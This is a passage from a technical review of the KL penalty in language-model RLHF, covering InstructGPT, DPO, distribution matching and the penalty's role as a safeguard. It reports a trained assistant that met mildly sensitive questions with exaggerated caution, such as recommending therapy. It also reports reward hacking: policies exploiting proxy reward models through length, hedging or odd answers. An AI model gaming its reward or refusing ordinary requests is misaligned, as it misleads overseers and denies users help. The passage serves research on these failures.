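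It is tempting to read the curve as showing that divergence itself makes summaries worse. Another experiment in the same project argues against that. Instead of training a policy, the team drew N summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Barring ties, this "best-of-N" method has a KL divergence from the SFT model of

log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is 3.2 nats for N = 64 and 6.6 nats for N = 2,048, the largest N tested. Reaching 250 nats would take around 10¹⁰⁹ samples, so the number of samples required limits how far best-of-N can diverge.

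At the same average reward, people judged the best-of-N and PPO summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policies were further from the SFT model. Some of PPO's divergence therefore neither raised the reward nor made the summaries worse. The curve supports the claim that optimising the reward model too hard makes summaries worse, and that a larger β is one way to optimise it less. It does not show that a KL penalty works better than stopping training early or choosing a smaller N.

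After training, a summary's probability under the reference model was also a poor guide to its quality. When people compared two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, they preferred the one with the higher probability under that model 54 per cent of the time. When both summaries came from the trained policy, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the SFT model only 47 per cent of the time. This is partly because people tended to prefer longer summaries, which have lower probabilities. Even so, the penalty's log π_SFT term no longer favoured better summaries, and was useful, if at all, only as a restraint on the policy.

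### What the reward model had seen

In the experiment with weak penalties, the policies moved far beyond the reward model's training data, which consisted of about 47,000 comparisons. The most heavily optimised summaries in that data came from a policy with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from its SFT model and from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats.

For the final reward models, Stiennon and colleagues added comparisons of summaries from the policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. By their published counts, about 12,000 of the nearly 65,000 comparisons involved at least one of these three policies. The final policies ended at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, so neither was further from the reference than the 19-nat policy, whose summaries people had already judged. These comparisons gave the final reward models much better coverage than the earlier one had, although a policy trained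 on a new reward model can move in a different direction from its predecessors.

The larger reward model probably still worked at that distance. It agreed with labellers on 70 per cent of pairs written by the SFT model and 62 per cent of those written by the trained policy. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, so the policy's summaries were harder to rank. The new labels were part of the reason the reward model still worked. With the same β of 0.05, the older reward model would have been scoring summaries about six times as far from the reference as any optimised ones in its training data.

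### InstructGPT and the second term

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to any request a customer might make. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to produce the SFT model. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts to provide training data for a reward model. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 more prompts, with no human labels.

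Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose the final SFT model, which served as the reference. They trained it for 16 passes through the data, although it began to overfit after one, because further training improved both its reward-model score and people's ratings. The policy therefore started from a model that already scored well on the measure it was about to optimise, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model.

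The full objective has two parts:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π(x) ]

The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's own responses. As in 2019, the reward model scores only the completed response, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Ouyang and colleagues give one reason for the penalty, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

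The second average is over text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. This term rewards the policy for still predicting that text well. Ouyang and colleagues call models trained with γ = 0 "PPO" and models trained with both parts "PPO-ptx". They use "InstructGPT" to mean PPO-ptx unless they specify otherwise.

The second term is also equivalent to a KL penalty. If D is the distribution of the pretraining text, the average of log π under D equals −KL(D‖π) minus the entropy of D, which training cannot change. Maximising this average therefore minimises a forward KL divergence. The main penalty is a reverse KL with a different reference distribution, so InstructGPT combines both directions.

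### Repairing the losses on public benchmarks

OpenAI added the second term because RLHF had made the model worse at some tasks. The PPO models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a given passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss of capability an "alignment tax", which might tempt developers to use a less aligned model.

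An obvious remedy was to raise β. If the penalty preserves a model's earlier abilities, a stronger penalty should preserve more of them. Ouyang and colleagues used SQuAD and DROP to compare this remedy with mixing in pretraining data.

| Change | SQuAD and DROP | Reward on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Larger γ | Losses reversed at a suitable value | Minimal reduction |
| Larger β | Never fully recovered | Significant reduction |

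Computing the KL penalty against the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results, so the drop in performance was not simply due to the SFT model having already lost those skills.

A more likely explanation is that the KL penalty is an average over responses to customers' prompts, and only 2.6 per cent of the prompts in the reward-model data were questions about a supplied text. Suppose the policy's probability for the correct next word in an encyclopaedia article falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If nothing like that article comes up in the customers' prompts, the KL penalty doesn't change, however large β is. But the pretraining term falls by γ × 0.69 each time training samples that word. A larger β can prevent such losses only indirectly, by keeping the network from changing much at all, which also prevents the changes that earn reward.

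The PPO-ptx models, which had pretraining data mixed into their training, did better than the PPO models on all the affected tests and surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. But they still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Mixing in pretraining data made little difference to labellers' preferences overall. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that it could make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contain that behaviour.

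Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, over those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole procedure, including the SFT stage, which accounts for part of the gain.

A probable flaw in the reward did affect the finished model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to reward it too. A hedged answer is presumably quite probable under the reference, like the carbon chains in the molecule experiments, so the policy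 could hedge more often with little increase in KL.

### The three papers side by side

The reasons below are those that each paper gives where it introduces the penalty.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | GPT-2 at a lower temperature, first trained on books for the style tasks | Model trained on human-written summaries | GPT-3 trained on labellers' example responses |
| Entropy bonus | Yes | Yes, to encourage exploration and prevent collapse | Not mentioned |
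| Limits of the reward model | Stay in the range where the reward is valid | Stay near outputs the reward model has seen | Mitigate overoptimisation |
| Part of the task definition | Yes, for coherence and topicality | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Source credited | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2019 | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | The 2020 summarisation project |

The concern about the reward model appears in all three papers, but its wording changed. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues described a region in which they trusted the reward. The 2020 paper referred to the outputs that the reward model had been trained on. InstructGPT's term, "overoptimisation", names an outcome, which the 2020 experiment had demonstrated. Overoptimisation can occur without unfamiliar text, and unfamiliar text without overoptimisation. A policy may exploit a preference for length or hedging while still producing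 familiar text, and it may write something unfamiliar that people would like.

By 2022 OpenAI had also separated the two purposes of Jaques's log-probability term. In InstructGPT, it relied mainly on the pretraining term to retain what the model had learned, because the KL penalty had proved worse at this, but still used the KL penalty to restrain optimisation.

Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 paper cites the control theorists Todorov, Kappen or Rawlik. The 2020 paper credits the penalty to the 2019 dialogue paper. It cites *Sequence Tutor*, which had cited all three theorists, only as an example of reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The InstructGPT paper cites the dialogue paper as an example of learning from human feedback and does not cite *Sequence Tutor*. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the training procedure that includes the penalty.

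By 2023 the penalty was so well known that it hardly needed a citation. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to reinforcement learning for learning from human feedback, describes the penalty as a typical addition to RLHF, used to "prevent the RLHF model from diverging too far from the original supervised policy".

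## The same closed form in language models: Bayesian inference, DPO and guided decoding

OpenAI trained its RLHF models with PPO towards an optimum whose formula was already known. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the formula in 2019, but without a reference or derivation, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Other researchers then began to use the formula directly, either to train a model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning or to steer a model without training it. These methods rely on the KL penalty for the same reason Todorov had chosen it, which is that it makes such formulas possible.

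### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* because they thought the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood". A policy trained on reward alone eventually produces only the output, or tied outputs, with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from errors in the reward, because it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In their view, the penalty is meant to keep the model's text varied, which is closer to the reason Jaques gave than to the one in the InstructGPT paper.

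Kappen and colleagues had interpreted the optimum over paths as an application of Bayes' rule, and the same interpretation applies to text. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

Filtering shows that this can be taken literally. The three outputs A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3. Suppose a judge accepts each sample from the reference with probability exp((r − 3)/β), where r is the sample's reward. At β = 1 the judge accepts every C, 14 per cent of Bs and 5 per cent of As. The accepted samples are then 67 per cent A, 18 per cent B and 15 per cent C, which is exactly the optimum of the penalised objective. But the judge rejects about 14 of every 15 samples at β = 1, and about 71 of every 72 at β = 0.5.

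The Bayesian reading accounts less naturally for the strength of the evidence, which β sets. The difference between two responses' reward scores is already the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other, so if those odds are the evidence, β should be 1. OpenAI's 2020 summariser used a β of 0.05, which raises the odds to the twentieth power, as if twenty independent labellers had agreed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

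Training is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. It can fail because the designer specified the wrong posterior or because the network approximates the right one badly. The 2020 summaries ending in "pls halp" came from a wrongly specified posterior. In 2019, GPT-2 fell short of the estimated optimum because it approximated the posterior badly, and longer training closed most of the gap.

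Korbak, Perez and Buckley also note that their view did not yet explain a finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted distribution gives this relationship if scores under the reference are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, the optimum has an average score s²/β above the reference's and a divergence of s²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is s√(2 KL). This formula describes the optima for different values of β, and a policy in the middle of training follows the same curve only if it passes close to those optima.

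### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong framework

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. It argues that reinforcement learning degenerates unless it also minimises divergence, and that minimising divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. It therefore attributes RLHF's success to divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation.

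The evidence for degeneration is good, and includes the gibberish that GPT-2 wrote in 2019 without a KL penalty. The Bayesian reading also explains why an entropy bonus did not help there. The bonus is equivalent to a uniform prior over token strings, almost all of which are gibberish.

Maximising reward still contributes something, because minimising the divergence from the reference alone just returns the reference. Any method that improves on the reference needs a target that favours some texts over others, and in RLHF the reward supplies that preference. The penalised objective and the divergence from the posterior differ only by a constant and a factor of β, so RLHF's success can't show whether reward maximisation or Bayesian inference is the right description. The Bayesian argument is a good one against maximising reward without a penalty, but not against reinforcement learning as a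 field, since Rawlik, Fox and others had put divergence penalties into reinforcement learning before anyone used them on a language model.

Collapse onto a single output is not always a fault, since someone who wants a document summarised may need only the best summary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

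### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

If the target is a distribution, a designer can write it down directly. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) does this with energy-based models, which give each complete text x a non-negative score P(x). Dividing each score by Z, the sum of all the scores, turns it into a probability. To forbid curse words, for instance, the designer can set P(x) to the reference model's probability for clean texts and to zero for the rest. The clean texts keep their relative probabilities, so the target does not push the model towards a single safe sentence.

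Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues extended the approach in 2021 to requirements on the whole collection of outputs, such as that half of them should mention women. Their target is the distribution closest in KL to the original model among those that meet the requirements. If one in ten of the model's biographies is about a woman and half should be, the target multiplies the probability of each of those biographies by 5 and of each of the others by 5/9.

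Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that reward maximisation cannot express such a requirement, because it scores one text at a time. They are right that a reward for each text does not specify the proportion, but the target is again an exponential tilt, and a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman would produce it at β = 1/log 9, or about 0.46. With distribution matching, the designer states the proportion and the method finds the coefficient, much as REPS does from a limit on divergence.

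The training rule resembles a policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of each sampled text in proportion to its reward. Distributional policy gradients replace the reward with P(x)/π(x), which shrinks as the model produces x more often. The rule minimises the forward KL divergence of the target from the policy, whereas RLHF minimises the reverse. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target, so the direction matters only when the network can't match it or training stops early.

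Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues made this rule less noisy by subtracting Z from the ratio. The difference is positive for texts that the model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. For A, B and C at β = 1, with the policy still equal to the reference, the ratios are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Without the correction, every sample's update raises that sample's probability, and the rare C gets twenty times the weight of A. Subtracting Z = 1.35 makes A's value negative and brings the average to zero. In experiments on controlling topic, sentiment and gender, the correction improved stability, sample efficiency and how well the models met their constraints.

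The paper's title ends "with no catastrophic forgetting", where catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a model learned in pretraining. The target's design partly supports this claim, because the target stays as close to the original model as the constraints allow. That design is weaker evidence that matching the target preserves more than a KL penalty does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe the results of Khalifa's method as comparable with those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The comparison supports anchoring the target to the pretrained model, whichever algorithm is used to approach it.

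In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls RLHF a special case of distribution matching and extends the method to translation, summarisation and code generation. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) describe a recent variant that uses no scores in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*. They train a model so that the statistics of its texts match those of real completions, and they report that it is as accurate as a model trained on automatically checked answers and predicts real text better.

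### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues put the closed form to its best-known use in 2023. RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons and then searches for the policy that is optimal for it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) restate the derivation in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts by solving the tilted distribution for the reward:

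r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a reply and π* the optimal policy. The last term is the obstacle, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. But the usual model of human comparisons, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses only differences in reward. It gives the probability that a person prefers reply y_w to reply y_l as

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),  where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

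Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is

σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this expression. In the example with three outputs, the optimum at β = 1 makes B about 2.02 times and C about 14.9 times as probable as under the reference. The logarithms of these ratios, 0.70 and 2.70, differ by 2, which is the true difference in reward. The policy therefore implicitly represents the reward model, and DPO does not have to compute Z.

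DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Todorov made a similar inversion in 2009, when he inferred a state cost from observed behaviour that he assumed to be optimal. His goal was to recover the cost, whereas developers use DPO to obtain the policy.

A drawback of the derivation is that the DPO loss depends only on replies already in the dataset. In RLHF with PPO, the policy writes new replies and the penalty applies to whatever it writes. Suppose that β is 0.1 and both replies in a pair start with probability 0.010. If training lowers the preferred reply to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.001, the predicted probability of that preference rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and the loss falls. A total probability of 0.014 has moved to replies that no labeller compared, and the loss does not depend on which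 replies received it.

The coefficient β doesn't cap the movement either, because if each pair has one recorded verdict, the loss at any β keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes identity preference optimisation as a variant that avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption and so keeps the KL regularisation effective.

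Lee and colleagues object to using the same β and the same reference for every pair. For each pair, their method checks whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two replies more clearly, and moves β in that direction. It estimates the policies at these nearby values by combining the current model's token scores with the reference's, so it needs no further training runs. In their tests, the method beat most other variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks. They also discuss TR-DPO, a variant that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so the reference no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

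Kim and colleagues question the comparison model. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. The normalising terms cancel for two complete replies to the same prompt, but if the replies are unfinished, a term remains for each that depends on its text so far. At the optimum, that term is β times the log of the text's desirability, in Todorov's sense.

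### Guiding a frozen model

The desirability of an unfinished text s has a simple meaning when only complete texts earn a reward:

z(s) = average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own completions of s

This is Kappen's average over uncontrolled paths, with texts in place of paths. The optimal policy picks each next token in proportion to its reference probability times the z of the text it leads to, so anyone who can estimate z can sample from the optimal policy without changing the language model's weights.

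Stephen Zhao and colleagues used this idea in 2024 in twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The method extends many partial texts at once, copies those with good prospects and drops others. Learned "twist functions" estimate the prospects, and the ideal twist function is z up to a constant. Weights on the samples correct for errors in the estimates. Kappen's 2005 simulations also removed paths along the way, but according to the cost already incurred, without predicting future cost.

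Controlled decoding, which Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains a separate scorer for partial texts and leaves the language model frozen. But its scorer predicts the average reward rather than desirability, the average of exp(r/β), and the two can rank openings differently. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4. At β = 1, the second has the higher desirability, 6.4 compared with 2.7, because later token choices can steer towards the rare high reward.

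Desirability is the right measure only when the model controls everything that happens next, which Jaques's dialogue bots did not.

Estimating z is hard because samples from the reference seldom reach rare good endings, a problem Kappen also faced. Calculating it exactly is infeasible. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that converting scores for whole texts into next-token scores takes time exponential in the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies.

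Blondel and colleagues also prove that the conversion always exists. Each token's score is its immediate reward plus a value for everything that could follow, and that value is log z once the reward includes the reference's log-probabilities. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore represent the tilted optimum exactly, including how it accounts for later tokens. If every token score is within ε of the correct one, the KL divergence from the optimum is at most 2Tε for texts of up to T tokens. For 100 tokens and errors of 0.01, that is 2 nats. If next-token models are short-sighted, as critics have said, this result implies that they haven't learned the right scores. The experiments used tiny synthetic models whose sums could be computed exactly, so they don't show that large models learn these scores.

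Tan and Hong apply the energy-based form to a model that repeatedly revises its answers. They make two strong assumptions about real models, that the reward for each revision is the gain in some underlying quality and that the pretrained model moves between answers in a suitably symmetric way. Under these assumptions, the revisions approach a fixed distribution that favours better answers.

### Who cites the control theorists

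These authors cite the control literature unevenly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues cite Todorov and Kappen for KL control and say that Jaques and Ziegler applied it. Korbak's paper with Perez and Buckley, from the same year, cites neither Todorov nor Kappen, and draws its link to control from Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference. Blondel and colleagues cite Korbak's Bayesian paper and a 2012 paper on dynamic policy programming that Kappen co-wrote, but not Todorov, although their value function is the logarithm of his. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), on ways to estimate the penalty during training, cites both Kappen's 2012 paper and *Sequence Tutor*. Dymetman's remark about rediscovery is therefore fair for some of this work, but not for the paper he co-wrote.

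### Whether the optimum is itself short of variety

Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the penalty with preserving the variety of a model's text. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the penalised optimum, and concludes from this that the model cannot collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

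Both rely on the same formula, from which the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities follows:

T(y₁)/T(y₂) = [Q(y₁)/Q(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

At β = 0.001, giving one output a reward 0.01 higher than another's multiplies its relative probability by about 22,000. The other output keeps a nonzero probability, as the proof requires, but is very unlikely to be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a nonzero probability is a poor test of variety. Korbak's claim holds when β is large compared with the differences in reward, but in RLHF it often isn't.

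Now suppose that a question has two correct answers, one common and one rare, with equal rewards of 1, and that wrong answers earn nothing.

| Policy | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1, adjusted reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
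| Reward alone | Any split | Any split | 0 |

At the optimum, the common answer stays nine times as probable as the rare one, as it was in the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse. "Collapse" is too strong a word, because the rare answer becomes five times as probable as it was. If the rare answer vanishes during training, the policy is not at the optimum.

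The rare answer may well vanish. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective and says that a KL penalty "merely opposes" it. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the gradient of expected reward for each score is the answer's probability times its advantage over the average reward. That is 0.144 for the common answer and 0.016 for the rare one, so the common answer's score rises nine times as fast, although the two are equally good.

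The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Distributional policy gradients use the same division. Because this division prevents collapse, a KL penalty is needed only to set how closely the policy follows the reference.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. They pick a good answer that the reference favours, then raise the reward of each rarer good answer by β times the log of the favoured answer's reference probability divided by the rarer one's. In the table this adds 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, to the rare answer's reward, which makes the two answers equally probable. In their experiments with language models and models of molecules, the change increased variety without lowering quality.

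The adjustment is designed to cancel the reference model's preference among outputs that score well. This helps if the score is right and the reference model is merely biased towards familiar answers. But if the reference model assigns an output low probability because it is garbled or false, and the reward does not penalize that fault, the adjustment gives the largest bonus to the outputs against which the KL penalty was the main protection.

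## The penalty as a safety measure: claims, tests and failures

The InstructGPT paper gave only one reason for the KL penalty, to mitigate overoptimisation of the reward model. The idea is that divergence from the reference measures optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training has selected outputs for their scores. Producing only the best-scoring thousandth of the reference's outputs requires a divergence of 6.9 nats, and producing only the best millionth requires 13.8. If the reward is slightly wrong, mild selection still picks mostly good outputs, while extreme selection increasingly picks outputs whose scores are too high. Limiting the divergence should therefore limit the harm from errors in the reward.

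### Three claims in one

In 2016 Magenta used a KL penalty to try to stop a melody model from exploiting simple rules, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used one to try to keep their policy where the learned reward was valid. After the 2020 summarisation experiment, it became standard to see the penalty as a safety measure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) says that it helps keep a policy from producing poor or unnatural language that the reward model scores highly. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) calls a KL constraint the most common way to mitigate such exploitation of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a fixed "divergence budget" as the consensus recipe and says that it constrains "optimization pressure".

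These papers trace the idea to different sources. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) credits the 2020 summarisation project with proposing KL regularisation against reward hacking, although Magenta had given a similar reason in 2016. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* cites Fox and colleagues, who used their penalty to guard against noisy estimates that more data would correct.

The safety reading combines three claims:

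1. The penalty keeps the reward model accurate. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts this most plainly, stating that staying near the starting policy "ensures" that the outputs resemble the reward model's training data.
2. A limit on the divergence bounds the damage, even where the reward is wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as the appeal of the method before they criticise it: very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely.
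3. The reference is safe to stay near.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A reward model can be wrong about ordinary outputs, as OpenAI found when its labellers favoured copied sentences. A policy can also stay close to a reference that is capable of harm, as GPT-2 did when a bug reversed the sign of its reward.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the reward model's score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score takes about four times the divergence.

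They explain this by supposing that training changes the policy by a small amount δ. The average reward changes in proportion to δ, because the starting policy was not the best one for this reward. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when the trained and starting policies are equal, so it changes in proportion to δ².

Because of this pattern, divergence is a reasonable gauge of how much training has raised the score, but it doesn't show whether the replies got better. To test how far they could trust the score, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss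 errors that both halves share.

Their KL penalty could have had little effect on the result. The coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the score. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. They write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Bai and colleagues also had a policy that was over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. It answered even mildly sensitive questions with exaggerated caution, such as by recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Its harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had little evidence, while its helpfulness score was well within the range. One cannot detect this imbalance from a single KL figure for the whole policy. Bai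 and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also collected new comparisons of replies from updated policies. In a test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included these newer replies.

### A simulated true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge hundreds of policies would have been too expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and the team treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

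In one failure, the policy wrote many answers to the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters scored them. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", but out of 100 it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed one of two formulas:

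best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but β is the penalty coefficient in this report.) a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they wear off. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Whatever the constants, best-of-n returns to its starting quality at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

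Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has less support, and it can't be right for very small divergences because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger proxies did better, with b falling smoothly as their size grew. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. The size of the policy hardly mattered. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, in which a larger policy would be a better prior.

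Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This supports the claim that a proxy is more accurate close to the reference. Simple noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, heavy selection would partly select for noise, but the gold score would keep rising. With equal variances, it would rise half as much as the proxy.

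However, the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. Out of 30,000 answers to the question about holes, the proxy picked one that begins "A pothole is a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it higher than "A sponge".

### A penalty compared with stopping early

In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so penalising the policy was no safer than stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. For this reason, the team set the penalty to zero in all its other reinforcement-learning experiments.

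They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's own constraint on each update was also active throughout, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

A penalty may still be more convenient than early stopping, because a strong enough one makes the run settle at some divergence by itself. But choosing β is as hard as choosing when to stop, because both require knowing roughly where the true reward peaks, and outside a simulation only fresh human judgements can show that.

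Gao and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that KL should not be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods. As in the 2020 summarisation project, reinforcement learning diverged further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and here it also diverged further for the same damage. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence. A safe limit found for one method may therefore be far too loose for another.

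### How much divergence the data can support

Direct preference optimisation shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits such methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove overoptimisation.

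Aouad and colleagues address something that Gao's team had left open, which is how the right divergence depends on the amount of human feedback. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy within K nats of a reference that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most

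σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The formula includes K because selection limits the gain, and a policy that diverges by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The logarithm accounts for the limited evidence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence brings no more gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

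In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains, both with best-of-n and with direct reweighting of samples. However, it rests on a very simple model in which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalise. The formula also levels off where Gao's curves fall, so it shows where further divergence brings no more gain but does not predict the decline.

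The inequality behind the limit from selection also bounds the damage a policy can do. If true rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy K nats away can be at most σ√(2K) worse than the reference. At 10 nats that is about 4.5 standard deviations, worse than all but about one in 250,000 of the reference's outputs. The claim that a KL limit bounds the damage is true under this assumption, but the bound permits very bad policies.

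### Quantilizers

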